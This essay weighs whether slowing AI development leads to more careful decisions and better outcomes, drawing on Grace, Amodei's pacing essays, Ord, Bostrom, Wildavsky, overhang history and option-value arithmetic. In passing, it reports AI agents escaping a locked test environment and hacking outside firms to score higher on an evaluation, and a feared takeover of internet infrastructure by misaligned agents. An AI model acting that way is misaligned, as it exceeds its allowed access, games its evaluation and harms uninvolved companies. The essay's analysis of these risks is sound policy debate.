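# Does slower AI development lead to more careful decisions and better outcomes?

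## What the question asks

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release more capable systems every few months. Some researchers have argued for years that the companies should slow down, and in 2026 the heads of several of them began to agree. Most versions of the argument assume that slower development will be more careful, and that more careful development will lead to better outcomes. In this debate, a slowdown is any reduction in the speed at which developers build or release more capable AI systems, from a two-week wait to a halt of several years.

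In *The first future and the best future*, Katja Grace (2024) suggested that care might deserve priority over speed in AI development even if there were no risk of AI killing everyone. The case for a slowdown usually starts from that risk, and Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, does think it makes slowing down worth trying. But she also argued that many different AI futures are possible, and that the first systems probably influence which one comes about, because each generation of systems shapes the next. If the first AI of roughly human ability were a brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain), she would expect a quite different sequence of events than if it resembled GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. People who push for speed are in effect asking to take the first future they can reach, and she thinks much better ones may be achievable.

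The three-paragraph post doesn't explain how going slower would lead to more care, or how more care would lead to a better outcome. A commenter asked for both mechanisms, saying they had often seen people assert this model but had never seen anyone spell it out. They had also studied the history of technology in some depth and found nothing to convince them that speed trades off against good results. One reply came close to conceding the point, saying that going slower gives you more time to look for good mechanisms but does little else.

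The challenge is fair. Grace's argument, if it works, shows that a good choice now would be very valuable, but not that people with more time would make one.

### Two links

The question has two parts that need separate answers. The first is whether slower development leads to more care, where care means effort spent finding out what could go wrong, comparing the options, and changing the decision in response. The second is whether more care leads to better outcomes. A mechanism for either effect is a causal step by which extra time changes what people know, decide or build.

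Suppose a graduate with two job offers persuades both employers to wait another two weeks. She calls people who work at each firm, reads the accounts, and changes her mind. Four months after she joins the firm that looked sounder, a buyer she had never heard of takes it over and closes her department. The extra time made her decision more careful, but this did not lead to a better outcome because no amount of calling would have revealed the takeover.

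Suppose a student gets a week's extension on an essay and starts it the night before the new deadline. Another draft would almost certainly have improved the essay, so the second link, from more care to a better result, was sound. The first link failed because she didn't use the extra week to take more care.

Slowing AI development might not make decisions more careful, since a company might hold back one model while its best people go on building the next. More careful work also might not improve outcomes. Researchers might work hard through an extra year and still not learn what makes very advanced systems dangerous, perhaps because such systems don't exist yet to study. Even if a delay leads to more careful decisions and those decisions help, the benefit has to exceed what is lost by waiting, such as medical treatments that arrive later, for the overall outcome to be better.

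### What slows down, and for whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build one in stages, starting with research into methods. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, which developers call environments, and receives a reward for success. The company then deploys the model, first to its own staff and later to customers. A slowdown can affect any of these stages.

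Slower AI development can mean slower research, slower training or later deployment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave examples of all three in the autumn of 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. It promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models.

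A pause is a slowdown in which a defined activity stops for a time, so the six-week delay is a small pause. A full pause would stop frontier development everywhere. The best-known request for something close to a full pause came in 2023, when Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

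These have different effects. Later deployment gives testers more time and keeps a model away from the public, but it doesn't prevent an attack during testing, when the company is already running the model. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

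Slowing research has a wider effect because it affects every later model, but outsiders can hardly check whether research has slowed. The 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching.) Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt.

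On paper, though, that exemption makes the wait a differential slowdown, which delays capabilities more than safety work, rather than a uniform slowdown, which delays both equally. In an invented example, dangerous models are four years away and the methods for making them safe are six years away. Halving the speed of everything would move the models to year eight and the methods to year twelve, so the unprotected period would grow from two years to four. If only capabilities slowed to half speed, the methods would still arrive in year six, two years before the models.

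A uniform slowdown may still be useful. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, an older forum post, separates three reasons for wanting a technology in, say, 50 years rather than 5. It might be better for the technology to come after some other development (ordering), to develop step by step rather than in a jump (gradualness), or simply to come later for some other reason (distance). A uniform slowdown can't put safety research ahead of the capabilities it is meant to handle, but it could give everyone else longer to adjust, because legislatures and hospital IT departments work at their own speed, whatever the laboratories do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have had this in mind when he said on a podcast, as quoted by Axios, that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around new levels of capability.

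Lead time is how far a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, which limits how long it can wait without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months (quoted in Tech Trenches). Once the lead is gone, more waiting by the same company mostly changes which developer is ahead. The effect on care then depends on how careful the new leader is compared with the old one.

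### Why the question became practical in 2026

Neither Amodei nor Altman signed the 2023 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explained that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His objection applies both to the link between slower development and more careful decisions and to the link between those decisions and better outcomes, since there was little for careful people to do and little reason to expect that what they learned would carry over to later systems.

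On 28 July 2026, people working at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, with the count at 1,224. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

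The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, so that society would have the option. This is a narrower request than the title suggests, because they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. They said the time gained from a slowdown would be used to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight."

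Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, went through that list clause by clause. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments today or machines that replace humanity later. He doubted that human security measures would be any use once AI systems were seriously improving themselves, and he asked how oversight was supposed to solve the problem. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, but he approved of the ambiguity because it let people with very different fears sign the same text. That may well have been good politics, but it leaves the second link open, because whether oversight or security leads to a better outcome depends on which of those risks proves to be the serious one.

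Six weeks later Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In an essay of 12 September, he gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training or technical progress. If that gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and they used the time to advance alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

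The "if" covers the first link, and Amodei warns against letting pacing become an empty exercise. He is also more specific than the July letter about the work to be done. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists his four uses for the time: operational excellence (roughly, running training and security without avoidable mistakes), alignment, interpretability (the science of what goes on inside a model), and more testing and evaluation. He adds public deliberation about how people should use the technology. Researchers and engineers at the companies would therefore use most of the time, whereas the July signatories put more weight on government and society. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he recognizes that delay can do harm.

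In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. This is the second link. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz answers that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but grants that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems.

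Others agree that care matters but dispute how much time it requires. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this is far longer than the US lead over China allows, and so would probably need an international agreement. He also thinks a year or two is too short to learn, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that slowing down is the wrong response because AI development needs to stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who eases off the accelerator when he needs to stop the car, and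 likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The analogy is persuasive only if the extra seconds don't help the driver see the edge, and Amodei and his critics disagree about whether they would.

The answer now bears on legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders have joined the calls for an AI bill. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants a law that slows frontier development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). President Trump had rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI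 Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

People hold three competing views on this question. Some think slower development does not by itself lead to better outcomes, because outcomes depend on what developers do and in what order, and more time alone doesn't improve either. Others think more time helps by default, because people learn mostly by trying things and correcting them, and mistakes with AI may be unusually hard to correct afterwards. Still others think delay helps only when there are models worth studying, someone has a plan for the time, and rivals don't just use it to catch up.

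## The view that slower development does not by itself lead to better outcomes

Some people who doubt that slowing down helps say that a delay only changes when things happen, so people lose something by waiting and get nothing in return. Others make the stronger claim that delay worsens the outcome, which would make it a mistake even if people lost nothing by waiting.

### The same events at half speed

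According to the rescaling argument, a slowdown that affects every part of AI development equally would not make decisions more careful. Suppose the next ten years of development took twenty, with everything happening at half speed. Each model would still appear after the same experiments, each safety method would arrive just as early or late relative to the models, and companies would make the same mistakes in the same order. The outcome would be the same because people at each step would know exactly what they would have known at the faster pace.

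The philosopher Toby Ord examined a closely related argument in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagined a burst of progress that puts everything one year ahead, including science, the economy, institutions and moral norms, and showed that its value depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, people gain. Quality of life tends to rise over time, so they swap a year at today's quality for another year at the final, much higher one. If progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner and people lose a year with nothing in return. He compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

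The same reasoning applies in reverse to a uniform delay. Suppose quality of life is 10 today and would reach 50 in humanity's last year. A one-year delay adds another year at 10. If humanity's end has a fixed date, the delay also removes the year at 50, so the total falls by 40. If progress causes the end, the delay postpones it by a year, so the total rises by 10. Anyone who expects AI to kill everybody should therefore want the extra year, but it doesn't make them more likely to survive.

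Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. But he treats speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others as a separate intervention, because it could change how long humanity lasts. The same distinction applies to slowing down. Suppose researchers finish two useful safety results a year and the first dangerous model is due in four years, when they would have eight results. Two different slowdowns would each delay the model until year eight.

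| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at half speed | 2 results | 4 results | 6 results | 8 results; dangerous model arrives |
| Only capabilities at half speed | 4 results | 8 results | 12 results | 16 results; dangerous model arrives |

If everything runs at half speed, developers reach the dangerous model with the same eight safety results they would have had in year four. Only the differential slowdown leaves them better prepared. A sceptic can add that doubling the rate of safety work, without slowing capabilities, would also produce sixteen results. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* cites the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as a precedent for this approach. They developed defensive techniques and spread them to cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. They also tried to talk rulers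 out of attacking, but the defences were useful even when that failed.

### State risks and transition risks

Whether timing matters in itself depends on the type of risk. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend exposed to it, which is a reason to hurry. For instance, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from the change to a new state, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. It creates no presumption for or against delay, because the risk depends on how well prepared people are when they make the change.

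Takeover by a badly aligned superintelligence is the usual example of a transition risk, but AI also creates state risks. In the first section's example, a uniform slowdown doubled the time that dangerous models exist without adequate safety methods, from two years to four. If the danger comes from criminals who use existing models every day, the longer period is about twice as bad. If it comes from the first run of each new model, and companies build the same number of models in both cases, the extra years add no danger.

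A little mathematics shows how the two risks trade off. Let *h* be the yearly risk of some unrelated catastrophe, and let *s(t)* be the chance that the transition goes well if it happens in year *t*. The chance of surviving both is then

*e*^(−*ht*) × *s(t)*.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the percentage increase in *s* is larger than *h*. Suppose *h* is 0.2 percent and *s* is 80 percent. A year of research that raises *s* to 81 percent increases it by 1.25 percent, well above *h*. A year that leaves *s* at 80 percent adds a 0.2 percent risk with no gain in safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, attributes a minimal model of this kind to Binder (2021), who found that it is best to stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In these terms, the rescaling argument is that a slowdown doesn't raise *s*.

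The value of *h* is also in dispute. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that the state risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI. If so, even slow safety progress would justify a wait. In his 2026 paper, he considers only the interests of people alive now and includes ordinary illness and ageing, which kill about 170,000 people a day. That makes the harm from waiting much greater, but it measures the harm in individual lives rather than in risk to humanity's survival.

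### What doesn't slow down

The obvious weakness of the rescaling argument is that no proposed slowdown would slow everything. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, the structure of DNA, penicillin and the atomic bomb, all arrive within a single decade. A country that votes every four years would have had two or three elections to deal with them, instead of twenty-five. Slowing AI down has the opposite effect, so even a uniform slowdown of AI gives legislatures longer to adjust.

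Some research also needs calendar time. A researcher studying how a model behaves over three months of use has to wait three months, however fast the company trains its next model.

This refutes the pure version of the argument, but not a weaker one. Much safety research uses the newest models, so slowing capabilities slows some of the safety work too. Opponents of the 2023 letter emphasized this, and claimed that alignment research had achieved little before 2020, when it had no capable language models to study. A real slowdown therefore falls between the two rows of the table. If capabilities work dropped to half speed and safety work to three quarters, researchers would have twelve results when the dangerous model arrived, which is still better than eight. The benefit depends on the difference between the two speeds, which people can't learn from a company's announcement of a delay.

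### Learning from mistakes

The stronger claim, that delay does harm, is older than the debate about AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies mostly become safer by trying things and learning from what goes wrong. Over the previous three decades, the US Congress had created or strengthened one safety regulator after another, a history that he and Adam Wildavsky recount in *Risk and Safety*. He contrasted two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, which he described as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). Resilience means coping with damage when it comes and recovering in better shape.

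Wildavsky preferred resilience because it lets society learn about dangers through experience. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, very large numbers of people in a free society take small steps into the unknown, and some come to harm. But the dangers become apparent before anyone has committed to a response, and society gradually learns to master them. A central authority that forbids the trial also prevents the discovery, an approach Wildavsky called "trial without error". In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) defended his view within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. He denied that the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought the discovery that accidents happen showed only that risk is part of life.

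Opponents of the 2023 letter applied similar reasoning to AI. They argued that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so developers need to see a system misbehave, correct it and check it again. In their view, a pause would interrupt this process by limiting alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. They also worried that society would have less practice with each level of capability before the next one arrived.

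During a pause in training new models, people would go on learning from the existing ones, and they might learn more if a replacement didn't arrive every few months. But they wouldn't learn about the failures that appear only in more capable models. How much that matters depends on how much researchers still have to discover about the current ones.

It is also unclear whether Wildavsky's argument fits AI. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, traced the argument to pervasive uncertainty, the complexity of economy and society, and the strengths of a competitive market in trial and error. Frontier AI has the uncertainty and the complexity, but a handful of companies conduct the trials, and the trials are not small, because each company releases one model to millions of people at once. Wildavsky himself agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent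 large-scale harm, according to the publisher Routledge's description of his book.

A reviewer for the Cato Institute praised his two chapters on how the human body overcomes infectious diseases and how ecosystems recover from disruption. His own examples also suggest where the exceptions lie, since a person can become immune to a disease only by surviving the first infection.

OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face was the kind of error Wildavsky had in mind. People noticed it, the damage was recoverable, and it helped change Amodei's mind about pacing. A company that had stopped training a year earlier might not have learned this. Some of the harm fell on outside firms that had never agreed to take part, which is a real objection, but trial and error did produce more care. This method would stop working with a system so capable that nobody could correct its first serious error, or one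 that could hide its errors from the people studying it. Wildavsky's argument is therefore a better reason to continue development now than to continue it indefinitely, and people disagree about how close such systems are.

### Capability overhang

Another objection is that progress may build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which large quantities of computing hardware are ready to run powerful AI systems as soon as somebody develops the software. In the debate about pauses, a capability overhang is the unused computing power or ideas that accumulate while developers are not allowed to build more capable models.

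If governments ban the training of larger models for some years, chipmakers will keep improving their chips during the ban. When it ends, developers can train a far larger model than anyone could have afforded before it. Capabilities then jump, and safety researchers get no time to study the intermediate models that would otherwise have been built first.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Opponents of the 2023 letter assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3-fold in a three-year pause and 16-fold in a ten-year one. A forum commenter who counted further gains, including an eightfold rise in what companies would spend on one training run, reached a factor of 32,000 for three years. The estimates differ so much because they assume different behaviour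 during a pause, and nobody has observed a long pause in AI.

AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace writes, looked for evidence in other technologies. Its *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs from the group's own 21 case studies of technological progress and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which track cost and production over time. The paper looks for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. It counts a graph with that shape as overhang only if something external caused the pause and better inputs, such as engines or materials, drove the later growth. It also looks for technologies that governments banned and then fully allowed again.

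Only the land speed record came close. It rose steadily until 1939, when the war turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of rapid progress followed. The record still didn't quite return to its earlier trend before progress stalled again. AI Impacts also points out that few people spent much money on the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner.

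The bandwidth of optical cables matched the expected pattern better, but the pause in its growth had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three changes at once, while most earlier steps had required one. The researcher couldn't find comparable production costs for alcohol from before and after US Prohibition (1920 to 1933), which had seemed a natural test because industry in general improved a great deal in those years. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

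The survey's short answer to its title question is "No." AI Impacts offers three more speculative explanations: governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and then skilled workers leave a field that has been banned, and makers of the input sell less of it during the pause. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them. But AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause would probably slow improvements in chips too.

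The survey suggests that a large jump is less likely, but it doesn't show how often overhang follows a pause. It found one near match in several hundred graphs, but most of those technologies never had an externally caused pause, and the survey doesn't give the share of such pauses that ended in a jump. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that in many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas in AI it might be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

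In comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on the forum LessWrong, readers also proposed a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers agreed to after the First World War, nearly stopped the building of new battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty system ended in 1936 and war came, the United States built warships very quickly. One commenter calculated that American carrier strength had grown more than eightfold by 1945, from 7.3 to 61.2, counting each small escort carrier as three tenths of a full-sized one.

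The survey found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. Its author stopped trusting the figures after talking to a naval specialist, as they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The specialist attributed the carriers to the war, which is a simpler explanation. That seems to me to explain why the shipyards were so busy, but it doesn't rule out that years of improvements in aircraft made each carrier more dangerous.

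Both sides should accept the commenter's further point that, even with an overhang, AI would almost certainly be less advanced at any given date after a five-year pause than it would have been without one. The danger is how fast AI could advance once the pause ends, and a government could reduce it by lifting the limits in stages. AI Impacts regards hardware overhang as bad and plausible, but thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

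### Losing the lead

A slowdown by one developer can also let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose a careful company has an 80 percent chance of reaching a dangerous capability before its rival. The chance of a disaster is 10 percent if the careful company gets there first and 20 percent if the rival does, so the overall risk is 12 percent. If the careful company delays and uses the time to cut its own risk to 6 percent, but its chance of being first drops to 50 percent, the overall risk rises to 13 percent.

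These numbers are invented, and others can give the opposite result. Waiting reduces the overall risk here as long as the rival's chance of coming first is below about 43 percent. If the rival's risk were 10 percent, the same as the company's before the delay, waiting would lower the overall risk to 8 percent. The objection therefore holds only if the rival is much less careful than the company and the company's lead is short. People who work at a leading laboratory have an obvious motive to believe that their rivals are much less careful.

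Among states, the argument usually concerns China. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness (2024), argues forcefully for staying ahead, on the grounds that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate those who don't. It also treats a lead over rivals as a margin for safety, but a lead provides that safety only if the leading country uses some of it to take more care.

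Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a different restraint on a race between states. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, and they compare this threat to nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a government that slowed down could still stop a rival from pulling far ahead. It would have to be willing to attack the rival's AI projects, however, which fits poorly with a policy of caution.

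### How pauses backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, including these worries. Several apply even if no pause happens. Campaigners who warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come may lose credibility, and their campaign may convince governments that AI is worth racing for. Some supporters may turn violent. AI companies may unite to defend themselves, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

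Other items concern bad design. Rules may produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work, and AI research may go underground or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian laboratories to the military, where it would get less outside oversight. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating.

A pause that people do respect could bring on a recession and sharpen conflicts over resources. It could also require a powerful apparatus of control. And it would prolong exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. (Supporters of a pause ask why more advanced AI would be likelier to reduce those dangers than to add to them, and Bostrom doesn't settle that.)

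The remaining objections concern when a pause starts and how it ends. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Amodei's reason for staying out of the 2023 campaign was similar. A pause that ends suddenly may lead to a rapid jump in capabilities as developers use advances that accumulated during it (an "overhang"). A pause that never ends would forgo all the benefits superintelligence could have brought.

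Supporters of a pause object that many of these harms would come from a failed pause. If research moves abroad, they argue, there hasn't been a pause in any useful sense. This is true, but it does little to defend a pause, because governments have to choose among the policies they can carry out. A bigger weakness in Bostrom's list of fourteen possible harms is that he doesn't say how likely each one is, which makes the case against a pause look stronger than it is. He also mentions that a failed campaign might still do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

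The harms also can't all happen together. An overhang does damage when a pause ends quickly, so it can't result from a permanent ban. Losing a lead requires somebody else to keep building, which a worldwide permanent ban would rule out. AI Impacts explains that overhang is so rare because bans tend to persist. The political coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is about to expire, and by then the industry that opposes it has less money and influence. Fear of an overhang could still help make a pause permanent, because officials who expect a dangerous jump when the pause ends may keep postponing the end.

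Bostrom suggests that such postponement could have a psychological cause, because people discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant one. A swimmer who has resolved to go in, for example, may balk at the cold water. Bostrom calculates that ordinary discounting would need a rate of about 50 percent per minute to explain this hesitation. Leaders with the power to launch superintelligence might likewise postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Repeated postponement could happen even if each person's preferences were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting some decades, then by the time those decades have passed, new people with their own reasons to wait will be in charge.

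He expects competition to prevent an endless pause in most cases, but it becomes a serious possibility when a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date. Such a pause would be a success for people who want superintelligence banned for good, as Casar and Sanders do, and a failure only for those who, like Grace, hope that a slower route leads to a better AI future.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company pauses while it is ahead, no new regulator is needed, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but he notes that it's unclear who leads now and that any lead is a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and of work moving to the military. An international ban with proper inspection is the most likely to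 become permanent, because it could keep development from moving elsewhere.

Bostrom also describes a more limited pause, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle. The inspections would make cheating harder, and the end date would make the pause less likely to become permanent. But chips would keep improving during the pause, and both countries would know exactly when they could start using them for large training runs.

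## The view that more time helps by default

People who want more time for AI development often have no single mechanism in mind for how it would help, and some think they don't need one. A patient who asks for a week before agreeing to surgery may have no plan for the week. She might talk to somebody who has had the operation, or notice that the pain is fading, and if she learns nothing new she can still have the surgery. One reader defended Grace's 2024 post in much this way, arguing that more information usually leads to better choices, that the first design of a thing is hardly ever the best, and that AI might lock in early choices before anyone could correct them.

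### What an extra year might bring

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) found it plausible that huge efforts to slow AI could be worthwhile even if they delayed it by only a couple of years. She expected existing safety research and policy work to continue during that time. Relations between countries also change often, so an agreement that looks hopeless this year may look possible next year. Public opinion can change quickly as evidence accumulates, as it did in February 2020, and people who had changed their minds might then allow further delay. Other things would also happen that nobody can list beforehand.

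An extra year also contains eight billion person-years, so people need to use only a tiny part of that time well for it to help. If one in a million went into useful work on AI risk, that would be 8,000 person-years.

The appeal to unlisted events is the weakest of these reasons. Grace describes a choice between doom today and doom after a couple of years of random events. Waiting is obviously better in that case, because random events can't make things worse than doom. Somebody who thinks the present course has an 80 percent chance of going well has more to lose from random events. For example, relations between the United States and China may worsen next year, and a worried public may lose interest.

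In *How to think about slowing AI*, written for a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Zach Stein-Perlman considers the time left before developers deploy "critical systems", which could cause an existential catastrophe if badly aligned. More of that time seems good to him for alignment research, governance, and showing people what powerful AI could do. But before supporting a particular slowdown, he would check three things: how much of the extra time falls close to the critical systems, how safe the laboratories building them are, and how inclined those laboratories are to coordinate.

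He thinks a "magic uniform slowing of all dangerous AI" would be great, with negligible downside. The rescaling argument doesn't apply here, because he imagines slowing dangerous AI but not safety research. The word "magic" indicates that he isn't describing a policy.

Grace has a more general argument for the presumption. She writes that some actions are good on almost any view of the world, while others are good only if a detailed theory is right and terrible if it's wrong. She puts slowing dangerous technology in the first group and races between superpowers in the second. The less thought people have given a question, the more they should stick to actions in the first group. Someone who has just thought of borrowing a large sum for a fancy car probably shouldn't do it, though a month's thought might show that they are an exception.

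I find this argument persuasive against a hasty decision to race, but it depends on how people classify AI. Wildavsky would have classed AI with new technologies in general, and anyone who calls it a dangerous technology already assumes most of what he would have disputed.

Grace also lists valuable technologies whose development she thinks people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. The list is good evidence that slowing a technology is ordinary, which many people around her had doubted, but it doesn't show that slowing leads to good outcomes. One entry is the US drug regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Grace tentatively favors slowing AI in the near term but says she could go either way.

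### Option value

Economists gave the presumption a precise form in two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They studied choices such as whether to build on wild land, where the building can't be undone and people will later know more about what the land was worth. They showed that simply comparing the average benefit of building with the average benefit of preserving favours building too much, because it ignores that somebody who preserves the land this year can still build next year with better information. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

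Suppose a company could release a technology today. There is a 0.8 probability that the technology is good and yields 100, and a 0.2 probability that it is bad and causes an irreversible loss of 300. The company can also wait a year before deciding, but it loses 5 by waiting.

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The company acts now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| It waits and learns the truth | 0.8 × 100 − 5 | 75 |
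| It waits, and a test catches half the bad cases with no false alarms | 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 − 5 | 45 |
| It waits and learns nothing, or ignores what it learns | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 − 5 | 15 |

All the gain from waiting comes from cancelling the release in cases where it would have done harm. The wait itself doesn't make the technology safer. A company that learns nothing releases anyway, because releasing still has the higher expected value, and it has lost 5 by waiting.

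The presumption for more time therefore rests on two conditions: information must arrive during the delay, and someone must be able and willing to act on it. Let *c* be the share of bad cases that the wait brings to light, and *p* the chance that the company then cancels the release. If there are no false alarms, waiting is worth

15 + 60*cp*.

This is more than 20 whenever *cp* is above one twelfth, or about 8 percent. That threshold is low, so somebody can reasonably want to wait without knowing what they will find. But because *c* and *p* multiply, a very low value of either is enough to make waiting the worse choice. If the truth always comes out but the company acts on bad news only one time in twenty, waiting is worth 18, compared with 20 for going ahead at once.

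False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If the test catches half the bad cases but blocks 30 percent of the good ones, that value falls from 45 to 21.

The example also assumes the loss is permanent. If the company could notice the harm and withdraw the technology after losing only 25, acting now would be worth 75, as much as waiting for perfect information. Wildavsky's case for trial and error amounts to the claim that most losses can be limited in this way. The reader who defended Grace's post expects AI to be an exception.

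The assumed loss of 5 from waiting is also disputable, because deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Waiting stays worthwhile until that loss reaches 60 with perfect information, or 30 with the test that catches half the bad cases.

### When a rival won't wait

Competition can make a company unwilling to act on evidence that its model is dangerous. If the company expects a rival to release a similar model next month, cancelling its own release may protect nobody.

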